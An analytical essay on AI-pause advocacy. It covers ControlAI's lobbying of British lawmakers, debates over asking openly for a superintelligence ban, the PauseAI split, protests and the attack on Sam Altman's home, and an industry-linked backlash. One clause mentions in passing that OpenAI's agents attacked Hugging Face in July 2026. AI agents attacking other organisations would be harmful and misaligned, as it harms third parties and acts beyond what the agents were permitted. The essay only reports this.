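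Disagreements would start during the halt. People who want to resume need researchers to keep studying alignment, probably on powerful models, and some institution that can approve the next step. People who want a permanent halt have no use for that institution and might prefer to destroy the chips. Carlsmith calls stopping all progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps "green-lighting". He thinks countries may struggle to judge one another's models without sharing valuable secrets. Elmore suggests stopping first and working out the details of a pause later. Countries could do the same with approvals, but they may need an approval process quite soon if some AI development continues despite the halt.

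The wording of the law would also favour one side. Supporters would have to win a new vote to keep a ban that expires on a fixed date, while opponents would have to prove safety to end one that lasts until someone does. In the second case, anyone who privately wants a permanent ban could keep asking for more proof. Allies could compromise on a long minimum period followed by regular votes on whether to continue. If they used the 20 years in *A Narrow Path* as the minimum, they could put off most of the argument until the 2040s, whereas a pause like Irving's could make them have it within months.

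## Whether asking openly for a ban costs credibility

People who want a ban on superintelligence, whether for 20 years or forever, have to decide whether to say so to politicians now. Some fear that a politician who hears about human extinction and a worldwide prohibition in one meeting won't meet them again. Others think this fear has kept the AI safety community quiet for years, while most politicians never heard the argument. Much of the evidence comes from Britain, where ControlAI has lobbied Parliament since December 2024.

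### Why some advocates ask for less

An adviser who starts by asking busy politicians for a ban may look like a crank and embarrass everyone else who works on AI risk. Asking first for something a minister could grant this year, such as independent testing of new models or more openness from developers, can build trust and let the adviser come back later for more. Advocates often describe this in terms of the *Overton window*, the range of policies politicians can discuss without seeming extreme.

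Campaigners might also get a bad version of what they ask for. *We're not ready* accepts that the world is far from prepared for models that could cause a catastrophe, but warns that advocating a pause now might lead to one that applies only in some countries.

*Our current big stupid* argues that people who wanted to stop anyone building dangerous AI wasted the decade from 2013 to 2023 by being too cautious. They mostly did research on how to build AI, it says, and thought it "gauche" to ask governments to make dangerous AI illegal, so they were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly open to regulation.

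### Ngo's two futures

In 2023, Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI and declared this as a conflict of interest, raised a different concern about what campaigning for a pause would do to the safety community itself. He described two ways it might develop.

In one possible future, safety researchers know more about the latest models than anyone else. The best young machine-learning researchers come to them to swap ideas and build demonstrations. When the public eventually demands regulation, governments can hire plenty of competent people who understand the risks.

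In the other, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but puts off many of the most capable researchers. Members exaggerate the risks of existing models to win support, and assume that anyone who isn't depressed can't be taking the problem seriously. Safety advocates obstruct useful alignment research because it might also make AI more capable, much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The regulations they win have many loopholes, because they care more about making a statement than about the details.

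Ngo admitted he was exaggerating. He thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, and asked advocates to look for ways to get the benefits without the damage.

One reader replied that the caricature could be reversed. In the first future, researchers might make steady progress on narrow topics, but too slowly to prevent a disaster, while drawing more talent into building AI. In the second, the movement might build a broad coalition, win national laws and international cooperation, and raise enormous sums, as environmentalists have for clean energy. Ngo accepted that his sketch was meant to appeal to intuition. He said he also wanted slower AI development, and that the disagreement was more about culture than policy.

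Another reader disagreed with his account of why people were turning to a pause. In this reader's view, they hadn't given up on alignment research, but they expected AGI sooner and doubted the research would be finished in time. The reader also guessed that environmentalism's bad habits took at least five years to develop, which might be too slow to matter for AI.

METR's technical experts were investigating OpenAI's agents in 2026, the same year that PauseAI UK gained tens of thousands of sign-ups. A pause movement evidently doesn't drive away all technical experts, but nobody knows how many researchers it has put off.

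### Alfour's case for speaking plainly

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, thinks many policy experts were wrong about what politicians would listen to. In a February 2026 essay, he wrote that before the campaign began, these experts had warned that politicians would not be receptive to talk of extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Some had recommended talking about current problems instead.

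Alfour divides lobbying into four steps: getting someone's attention, informing them, persuading them and helping them act. He considers persuasion the easiest, because politicians don't want to die either. Most have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. ControlAI therefore sends cold emails, briefs whoever agrees to meet, and then asks for public support. He thinks policy groups shouldn't worry about the Overton window until they have informed politicians.

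By his account, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on the subject. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to say publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and push for an international ban. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* records that a speaker in the later debate cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent and recalled the Warnock committee, which helped set a global standard for in vitro fertilisation well before the science had caught up.

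These results support Alfour's narrower claim that politicians will listen to people who mention extinction. A small group with no contacts mentioned it and still won over 112 of them.

But they are weaker evidence about the effect of asking for a ban, because the statement the lawmakers signed didn't ask for one. Its signatories noted that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives had called the risk of extinction a global priority. They agreed that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, while specialised AI brings growth and better public services. They asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. A lawmaker could sign this and still prefer licensing to prohibition. ControlAI briefed people frankly about the worst case and then asked for something fairly moderate, which is partly what the cautious advocates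 recommend.

### What the critics found

One critic counted the names and found that only 35 of the 112 belonged to MPs in the 650-seat House of Commons. The others sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic also found that 33 MPs had signed a motion from the same month calling for restrictions on chatbots that could harm people's mental health. If nearly as many MPs will sign an unrelated complaint about AI, the 35 signatures may show only that some MPs dislike AI.

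That comparison is a little harsh, because MPs sign motions of this kind all the time and commit themselves to very little by doing so, whereas few politicians anywhere had signed a statement about extinction. Worrying about chatbots is also different from worrying about superintelligence, even if the same MPs worry about both.

The critic then picked five of the MPs at random and searched online for what they had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence and the need for global cooperation, though even he did not seem to treat AI as one of his main concerns. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. Five MPs is a very small sample. Even if half of the 35 were speaking out about superintelligence, a random five would include at most one of them about one time in six.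 A search also misses private conversations with ministers. But the critic had asked whether AI takeover was among the top five issues for even one MP, and nobody in the discussion named one.

The critic was also unimpressed by the Lords debates, since the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day. The critic added that Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. ControlAI's supporters were therefore using results from the kind of work that Alfour's essay dismisses as a distraction.

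Alfour replied that he meant the essay to show that experts had been wrong about what politicians would tolerate, not to report on ControlAI's impact. He also complained that the critic had overlooked the briefings and the debates. The critic admitted overlooking the debates but did not concede the main point. Alfour had also accused people at testing organisations and policy groups of avoiding the work that matters, and the critic thought he needed evidence that ControlAI's approach works better than theirs to support that claim.

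Other readers were more generous. The head of a French group that does similar work found the total impressive. Another reader asked how much effort each signature had taken, and whether ten times the money could get 350 MPs, a majority of the Commons, to sign.

### From signatures to bills

Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions from real ones. The reader argued that attention and information may be enough to get a signature on a vague statement, but that a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money requires politicians to believe the argument well enough to fight for it. Alfour answered that he wants a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

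| Action | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signing a statement | More than 125 UK lawmakers and 30 Canadian ones |
| Speaking in a legislature | Two Lords debates, hearings in Canada |
| Proposing an amendment | A UK shutdown power with 11 co-sponsors |
| Asking for a ban by name | More than 70 UK lawmakers |
| Introducing a ban | A bill in the UK and one in the US |
| Winning government support | The UK government refused |
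| Passing a law | None |

The number of British signatures has grown slowly since the winter. It reached 125 on 5 May, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still put it at just over 125 in August. ControlAI may have run out of easily persuaded lawmakers, but Alfour had said in February that the group was moving from collecting support to getting supporters to act. It was also working in other countries. Andrea Miotti, in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), counted 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March, and the total was above 400 by August.

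In March a group of MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On 8 September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the amendment, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that ControlAI had drafted it. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict work leading up to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban.

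Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Their request is better evidence for Alfour's view than the 112 signatures, because these lawmakers backed a ban. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May, so if most of the 70 came from that group, the stronger request lost ControlAI only a minority of its supporters.

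The UK government declined to back a ban on superintelligent AI but was open to narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In February it had promised to legislate "where necessary", but carefully (Westminster Brief, *AI Superintelligence*, 2026). The cautious advocates can point out that the narrower measures are the ones with a chance of being adopted. ControlAI can reply that asking for a ban evidently didn't stop the government from considering them, and may have encouraged it to. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which would have given any government a reason to look at AI and national security.

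Sobel's bill is unlikely to become law, since private members' bills rarely do without government support, but he argues that it will "compel the government to reckon with the threats". In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Their bill has to pass a Congress whose Republican majority favours AI development.

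For someone who wants to prevent extinction, only the last row of the table counts directly, and even a British law would do little unless the United States and China followed. The earlier rows matter if they make the later ones more likely. The Climate Change Act of 2008 began with a campaign that collected signatures from 412 MPs. ControlAI has around a tenth as many, and no government supports it yet.

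### Why there is no comparison group

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author compare the campaign with eight other British ones, on issues including climate, Palestine and a referendum on leaving the European Union. They calculate that about three full-time staff recruited roughly 94 lawmakers a year, and that just under half of the politicians who met with the campaign and were not already supporters then signed. They rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most efficient they found, especially for a group that started without contacts, celebrities or public demand. Both writers disclose a conflict of interest, since they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded.

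The ranking depends on which legislators are counted. ControlAI's total of 125 includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and only about half of the other 93 are MPs, so it recruited around 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, the campaign for a referendum, recruited 87 in about a year, with three to five staff working on Parliament. But it also had a sympathetic press and a public that already agreed with it, so ControlAI's result may still be more surprising.

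All eight of the other campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so comparing ControlAI with them can't show how often small groups with an alarming message fail. More importantly, none of the eight asked for modest AI rules. To learn whether frankness about extinction helps, someone would have to compare ControlAI with a similar team that briefed similar politicians in the same months but talked about testing and transparency. Nobody has done this. The politicians who accept ControlAI's invitations may also be more worried about AI than those who ignore the invitations.

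The cautious advocates fear that asking openly for a ban damages their credibility with some politicians, and these figures don't measure that because they only count supporters. About half of the politicians who weren't already supporters didn't sign after a briefing. Some may have been busy or wanted to think about it. Others may have decided that people who worry about AI are unreasonable, and become less willing to meet the next group.

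ControlAI could find out by randomly assigning the next 160 politicians who agree to a meeting to two equal groups, one that hears about extinction and a ban and one that hears about testing. A year later, it could check what each politician had done and whether they would meet another AI safety group. This would give much better evidence than either side has now, although with 80 politicians in each group, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. The politicians would also talk to one another, which could affect the results.

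ControlAI might object to running it, since Alfour thinks it would be wrong to hide the risk of extinction from the second half.

### Whether it is honest to ask for less

Alfour's argument is partly moral. He thinks that people who work on AI policy because they fear extinction should say so clearly, even if they could achieve more by keeping quiet. He calls the community's habit of finding respectable alternatives to telling the public what they believe "The Spectre". These alternatives include testing models, funding think tanks and joining a lab's safety team. He sees this as a shared habit, not a conspiracy. He criticised Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, for leaving extinction out of a report on AI trends.

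This principle applies to fewer people than Alfour suggests. Someone who wants a ban but tells a minister only about transparency is concealing something the minister would want to know. But asking for better testing is honest if the person asking thinks it is the best available policy. An engineer who publishes test results doesn't mislead anyone by leaving out a forecast about the end of the world. One reader also objected that an interpretability researcher may be better at research than at talking to politicians, and that lobbyists need the evidence such researchers produce.

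People can also apply the principle to ControlAI's own record. Before the present campaign, it called for laws against deepfakes, which are faked images, video or audio of real people. It warned that anyone with internet access could make one from a single photo or ten seconds of recorded speech, and that people used them for fraud, harassment and sexual abuse. A second critic called the deepfake campaign misleading because they thought it greatly exaggerated the problem and relied on cherry-picked statistics. The critic guessed that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down.

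Alfour denied misleading anyone. He said the campaign's page made clear arguments, that a longer report backed them up, and that most people consider sexual deepfakes abhorrent whether or not they have heard of superintelligence. He asked the critic which passages exaggerated the problem, and by how much. The critic's charge of bad faith was a guess, and no one in the discussion offered evidence for it.

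The campaign is awkward for Alfour even if every statement in it was true. He says ControlAI began with short campaigns, including this one, "to get things going funding-wise", and that it talked about extinction among many other things. That is close to what he condemns in others. He is open about this, and says ControlAI has experienced the Spectre itself. The first critic was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, because such campaigns often lead people into dishonest scaremongering. Both men think advocates shouldn't use a smaller problem as a cover for a bigger one, but they disagree about whether testing and transparency are a cover.

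### Whether the warning itself speeds up the race

Ben Landau-Taylor, who was active in the online community around Yudkowsky's writing until about 2016, is more worried that politicians will believe the warning than that they won't. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), he argues that the community's members set out to warn people about superintelligence but instead convinced ambitious people that it was possible and enormously powerful.

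DeepMind's founder met its first investor, Peter Thiel, at an event run by the Singularity Institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two of the movement's leaders, one of them the head of MIRI, why raising awareness wouldn't start a race. Both said it plausibly might. Landau-Taylor expects lobbying governments to start one too. He writes that if the United States becomes convinced that AI will decide humanity's future, it will develop AI for military purposes, as it has other powerful technologies.

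He also doubts that delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a later government would handle superintelligence less well than this one. He would rather put the effort into improving institutions in general.

Readers discussing *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* objected that many advocates want time for alignment research, which accumulates even while governments deteriorate. Another objection was that most AI policy groups ask for things like transparency and safety research rather than campaigning for a pause. One reader thought that military officials, who are used to thinking about enemies, might be more careful with AI than Silicon Valley was.

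A PauseAI organiser complained that Landau-Taylor had criticised the group without attending its open meetings, and then answered his question about what the time gained by a pause would be for. The organiser argued that a world whose governments and voters understood AI well enough to agree on a treaty would be better prepared for AI, whatever happened during the pause. This is a good reply to the claim that delay achieves nothing. It is a less convincing reply to the concern about military danger, because a government could become convinced that AI is important and start a weapons programme long before it agreed to a treaty.

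Landau-Taylor's history is accurate enough to be uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the labs would never have existed without the warnings. Even without them, someone would probably have noticed that computers were getting cheaper and neural networks were improving. His essay also relies on there being no particular reason to expect AGI soon, which was easier to believe in January 2025 than it is now. His main prediction hasn't clearly come true or failed. By autumn 2026 the US government had neither stopped frontier AI nor taken it over, and had settled for a voluntary accord with the companies.

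The campaigners' best defence is that they now describe superintelligence as something nobody can use. Sobel told Parliament that it "would not be a tool that we can leverage". A politician who believes this has no reason to want superintelligence. But the people who founded the labs had also heard about the danger, and many of them concluded that they should build it first, carefully. ControlAI could check whether politicians react the same way by asking them, after a briefing, what Britain should do if other countries refuse to stop.

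## Backlash, protest and harsh criticism of lab staff

Most people who want limits on AI lobby, publish or march lawfully. A few chain office doors shut or publicly call lab researchers sellouts. Some of their allies fear that voters and politicians won't distinguish these few from the rest, and that they will discredit everyone. Others think they make everyone else look reasonable.

A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argues that blockading a company's office while talking about extinction won't persuade any passer-by, and will only make the protesters look like a "doomsayer caricature". The critic compares it to staging an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century, long before scientists agreed about the climate. But PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* makes protesters responsible for obeying the law, and the people who blockaded OpenAI belonged to a different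 group, Stop AI. The critic may have confused the two groups, which is the mistake that moderates worry about.

The donation page *PauseAI US* gives the more hopeful theory. The group wants a treaty, but expects "most of our positive impact" to come from moving the Overton window, which would make it easier for politicians to support more moderate safety measures.

### What research finds about radical flanks

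A movement's extreme wing can help or hurt its moderates, an effect social scientists call the *radical flank effect*. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI, but there is evidence from other movements.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). People read about a moderate group campaigning on animal rights or climate change, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group never changed, but participants saw it as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more when the radical group used tactics such as property destruction or violence. A group with radical aims but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

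The experiments suggest that Stop AI's blockades would help the moderates more than PauseAI US's demands would. This is awkward for PauseAI US, which obeys the law and hopes to move the Overton window by demanding more than the moderates do. The experiments did not test harsh criticism of individuals.

Radicals can also reduce support for the cause. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments on several movements. People who learned of extreme protests, such as blocking a highway, supported the movement less, partly because they thought the protesters were immoral. Both results could be true, since moderates could gain support by comparison with radicals while the movement as a whole loses it.

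Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a far more moderate group. This was not an experiment, so something else may have drawn people's attention to both groups.

Violence has a worse record than peaceful protest. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock studied 106 nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence between 1900 and 2006. They found that campaigns with an armed movement fighting for the same cause tended to attract fewer people and were not consistently more or less likely to succeed.

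The positive effect also depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments could do so easily, but two of the main groups in the AI movement are called PauseAI and PauseAI US. When da Rui and Fournes noted that their case for PauseAI did not cover PauseAI US, a commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* replied that the public doesn't make that distinction and that whatever one group does reflects on the other.

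### The break between PauseAI and PauseAI US

By early September 2026, PauseAI had decided to go further than a note. Its chief executive emailed supporters to say that PauseAI "officially disendorses" the leadership of PauseAI US, and that it looked forward to working with American volunteers.

The stated reason was how PauseAI US talks about people. PauseAI endorses criticism of harmful actions but condemns attacks on character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also said the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring to the table. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* makes clear that the objection is moral first and tactical second, so PauseAI would reject personal attacks even if they helped.

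Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in them. When Joe Carlsmith published a long and troubled explanation of his decision to join Anthropic, she replied "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Elmore thinks his decision is worse because he had written that technology of the kind Anthropic builds had a significant chance of destroying humanity's whole future.

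According to one of her critics, she argues that humanity is in an emergency and that polite criticism is too easy to ignore. By the same account, she argues that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that public condemnation brings in donations and recruits. Bengio, by contrast, urges lab staff to leave without judging those who stay.

### Whether to condemn people or only what they do

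Several people who dislike Elmore's manner still thought PauseAI had given a bad reason for the break. They argued that actions are the best evidence of character, and that the public needs to judge character when so much depends on whether a company's leaders keep their promises. One objected that if someone keeps overstating AI's present dangers, the remedy is accuracy and nobody would call the exaggeration a form of violence, and that the same goes for unfair claims about people.

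A second argument is that someone who says a company may kill everyone, but chats amiably with its staff, can seem not to believe it. Some supporters add that a lasting halt would require AI research to become taboo, which is unlikely while a job at a frontier lab is a mark of success. One podcaster, who often agrees with Elmore's judgements but thinks she doesn't always back them up, said that seeing her go further makes it easier for him to speak more harshly, which is a kind of radical flank effect on an ally. Another reader doubted that moral condemnation had worked well for animal advocates, whose movement Elmore knows.

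The best objection to condemning lab staff's character is that campaigners usually can't know it. If the campaigners are right, a researcher who thinks alignment will probably work is mistaken, but may not see anything wrong in what they are doing. One commenter proposed that organisations report what they can verify, such as a safety commitment a company made and later weakened, and leave verdicts on motives to individuals speaking for themselves. Thousands of members who have never met the person will repeat an organisation's verdict as a party line. The commenter's rule seems more workable than PauseAI's because it restricts what an organisation says without implying that character is irrelevant.

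Harsh criticism may also lose campaigners the help of safety researchers at the labs. These researchers write papers that a pause group can show to politicians, and they are less likely to help people who want to put them on trial. Elmore has written about holding AI developers to account the way the Nuremberg trials held Nazi leaders to account. Her defenders said a fair trial is civilisation's alternative to violence, and that existing laws against reckless endangerment might already apply. Her critics replied that most people associate Nuremberg with hangings and with crimes that were defined only after they were committed. They added that opponents with no way to back down fight harder.

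Neither side has much data. One person delayed joining PauseAI UK because they assumed Elmore's approach was PauseAI's. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee was pleasantly surprised to find the pause campaigners' strategy, including nonviolence and work towards a treaty, more reasonable than expected. These accounts suggest that the movement's reputation puts some people off. Elmore's recruits would presumably describe a different experience, and nobody has counted either group.

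The break makes sense on both theories. PauseAI should distance itself from harsh critics if they damage moderates, and if they help moderates by contrast, the public has to know that they are a separate group. One commenter suggested that Elmore give up the name and start a more openly polemical organisation, so that the movement could play good cop and bad cop.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

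Elmore limits her harshness to words. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had "kicked out" two activists who wanted to break the law. They founded Stop AI in 2024 with an explicit policy of nonviolence. In November 2025, one of them allegedly assaulted another member during an internal dispute and renounced nonviolence. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police he was threatening to murder people there. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that Stop AI denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. Stop AI later said it had removed both founders from its leadership that year.

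Prosecutors say that on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail over the fence of Sam Altman's home and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. Nobody was hurt in the attack. The charges include attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports prosecutors' claims that he had written against AI companies and carried a list of executives' names and addresses. His lawyer told reporters in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

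Journalists asked both protest groups about the accused man. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said he had joined its public Discord server, an online forum, about two years earlier. He had posted 34 messages there. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that, according to PauseAI, none explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous". Goldman quotes a December 2025 post in which he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after a member answered with a firm yes.

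These accounts show that he visited both forums and that neither group gave him a role, but not why he did what prosecutors allege. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence, and that nobody should be surprised. She also said that Elmore had never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. Lubrano thinks that ignoring people's concerns breeds resentment that sometimes turns violent, as it did with the Luddites. Either explanation could be true of people in general and still not apply to this case.

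Advocates had practical as well as moral reasons to condemn the attack. *You can't trust violence* argues that terrorism would help critics discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. It would also push governments to treat AI as a security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. A group that wants a treaty needs that cooperation. The attack doesn't seem to have stopped the movement growing, given PauseAI UK's surge in September, but it may have put some people off.

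### The blockade trial

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let them continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused.

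One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that a jury convicted her of four misdemeanours, and that the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Stuart Russell had testified for her as an expert, and she said she was surprised that the jury still convicted her. But the jurors had to decide whether she had broken the law, so their verdict is weak evidence of whether they believed Russell.

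Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. She was the first to be sentenced to jail, but a Stop AI co-founder had already spent time in the county jail awaiting trial in December, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*.

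In *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (2026), the political scientist Holdo defends protests like this one, arguing that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt because disruption forces people to confront what they would rather not know. The argument concerns what protesters may or should do. It doesn't show that blockades persuade anyone, and Kaufmyn's group has had trouble gaining support in its own city. Kaufmyn and her fellow organisers had already begun to move their demonstrations from the companies to City Hall, because legislators have the power to stop the companies.

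Holdo reports that Max Tegmark, the most prominent campaigner for keeping AI to tools, found it farcical that a 69-year-old woman should go to jail for a nonviolent protest while chief executives who say their products may cause human extinction do not.

### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that drew more than 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI then became more salient to the public in one week than it had in the previous year. It also reports that, almost immediately after the thread, dozens of accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI as doomers, woke, or members of a cult.

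Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts and sort them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising the evaluator METR, and claiming that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Critics had long used versions of all nine, but each spiked straight after the resignation.

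Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or its political allies. They included two industry-linked advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy. The White House joined in by sharing a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", around the time President Trump called fears of an AI takeover "a HOAX".

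This is good evidence that people with money at stake promoted the backlash, but weaker evidence that they organised it. Johnston searched for accounts that were pushing the narrative, so it isn't surprising that the busiest ones had motives to push it. People who share an opinion often post about it on the same day without planning to. Johnston also found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think the companies invented the danger as hype. Johnston acknowledges that plenty of well-funded groups are promoting the opposite message.

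The backlash would very probably have come without Stop AI, once limits on AI looked politically possible. The campaign peaked after Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. If radical tactics had provoked it, it should have peaked after the firebombing of Altman's home in April or the jailing in August. Critics also targeted METR, which has never taken part in a blockade. Johnston thinks they probably turned on groups like METR because Amodei's essay promised outside evaluators much more access. Leading the Future had also existed since August 2025, eight months before the firebombing.

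The radicals may still have made the verbal attacks more effective. Weiss-Blatt had linked the firebombing to "AI doomers" months earlier, and anyone who wants to make regulation sound extreme can use the same material. Measuring this effect would require finding out how many people believed the attacks because of the violence, which can't be learned from a count of posts.

The events of September also count against the theory that radical flanks help their movements. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, wrote that events since Coxon's resignation had opened the Overton window about as wide as it was likely to get. His account suggests that a respected insider did more in a week than protesters had done in years. Harsh criticism might have helped Coxon to leave, or it might have made colleagues unite against the critics, but nobody has reported asking them.

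### Whether funders stay away

Moderates also worry about money. In a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate Black organisations grew as radicals became more prominent in the 1960s. Some people in AI safety claim that their own donations have instead fallen as radicals have become more prominent.

One commenter on the PauseAI break said the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety work, had blocked all grants to advocacy and to anything resembling a call for violence, including jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter also said the fund had more or less told PauseAI that this was why it couldn't have a grant, and that large donors were angry partly because of PauseAI US. This account is secondhand, but if it is true, the ban on advocacy would have excluded PauseAI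 however politely everyone behaved.

Pause advocates are short of money, but it is harder to establish why. *One year of PauseAI UK* disclosed that the group had no funding beyond mid-2026. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore asked effective altruists for donations while telling them that she no longer considered herself one and that many of them were part of the problem. But at least one large organisation is not avoiding pause advocates. Goldman reports that PauseAI's biggest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the leading campaigner for tool AI.

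### Whether offering tools softens the backlash

Tool campaigners can answer the charge that they are enemies of progress by pointing out that they want AI that finds drugs and reads scans. They also firmly condemn violence. On the day Sam Altman's home was attacked, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). If opponents mainly object to gloom and extremism, campaigners who propose something positive should attract less hostility than those who only want to stop something.

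There is no direct evidence that they do, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. The Superintelligence Statement praises AI tools in its preamble, but a White House adviser still called it a "Stop AI" letter. The September campaign treated support for any government regulation of AI as extremism. METR was not spared, although it asks for much less than any tool campaigner does.

Part of the reason is that some opponents already understand the offer. A company that hopes to sell autonomous agents gains nothing from an assurance that cancer research may continue. The offer is more likely to persuade voters and undecided politicians, who have no such stake. Over 100 British lawmakers signed ControlAI's statement, which praised specialised AI, but nobody tested a version without the praise, so its effect is unknown.

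Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether offering useful tools protects support for a ban on superintelligence from backlash. They could show one group of voters a proposal for a ban, and another group the same proposal with a programme of medical and scientific tools attached, then show both groups the "doomer cult" posts from September and compare how far support fell. Half of each group could also read a news report about the blockade. The 2022 experiments suggest that the report would make tool campaigners look more moderate, unless readers assumed that Tegmark, who had defended Kaufmyn, sided with the blockaders.
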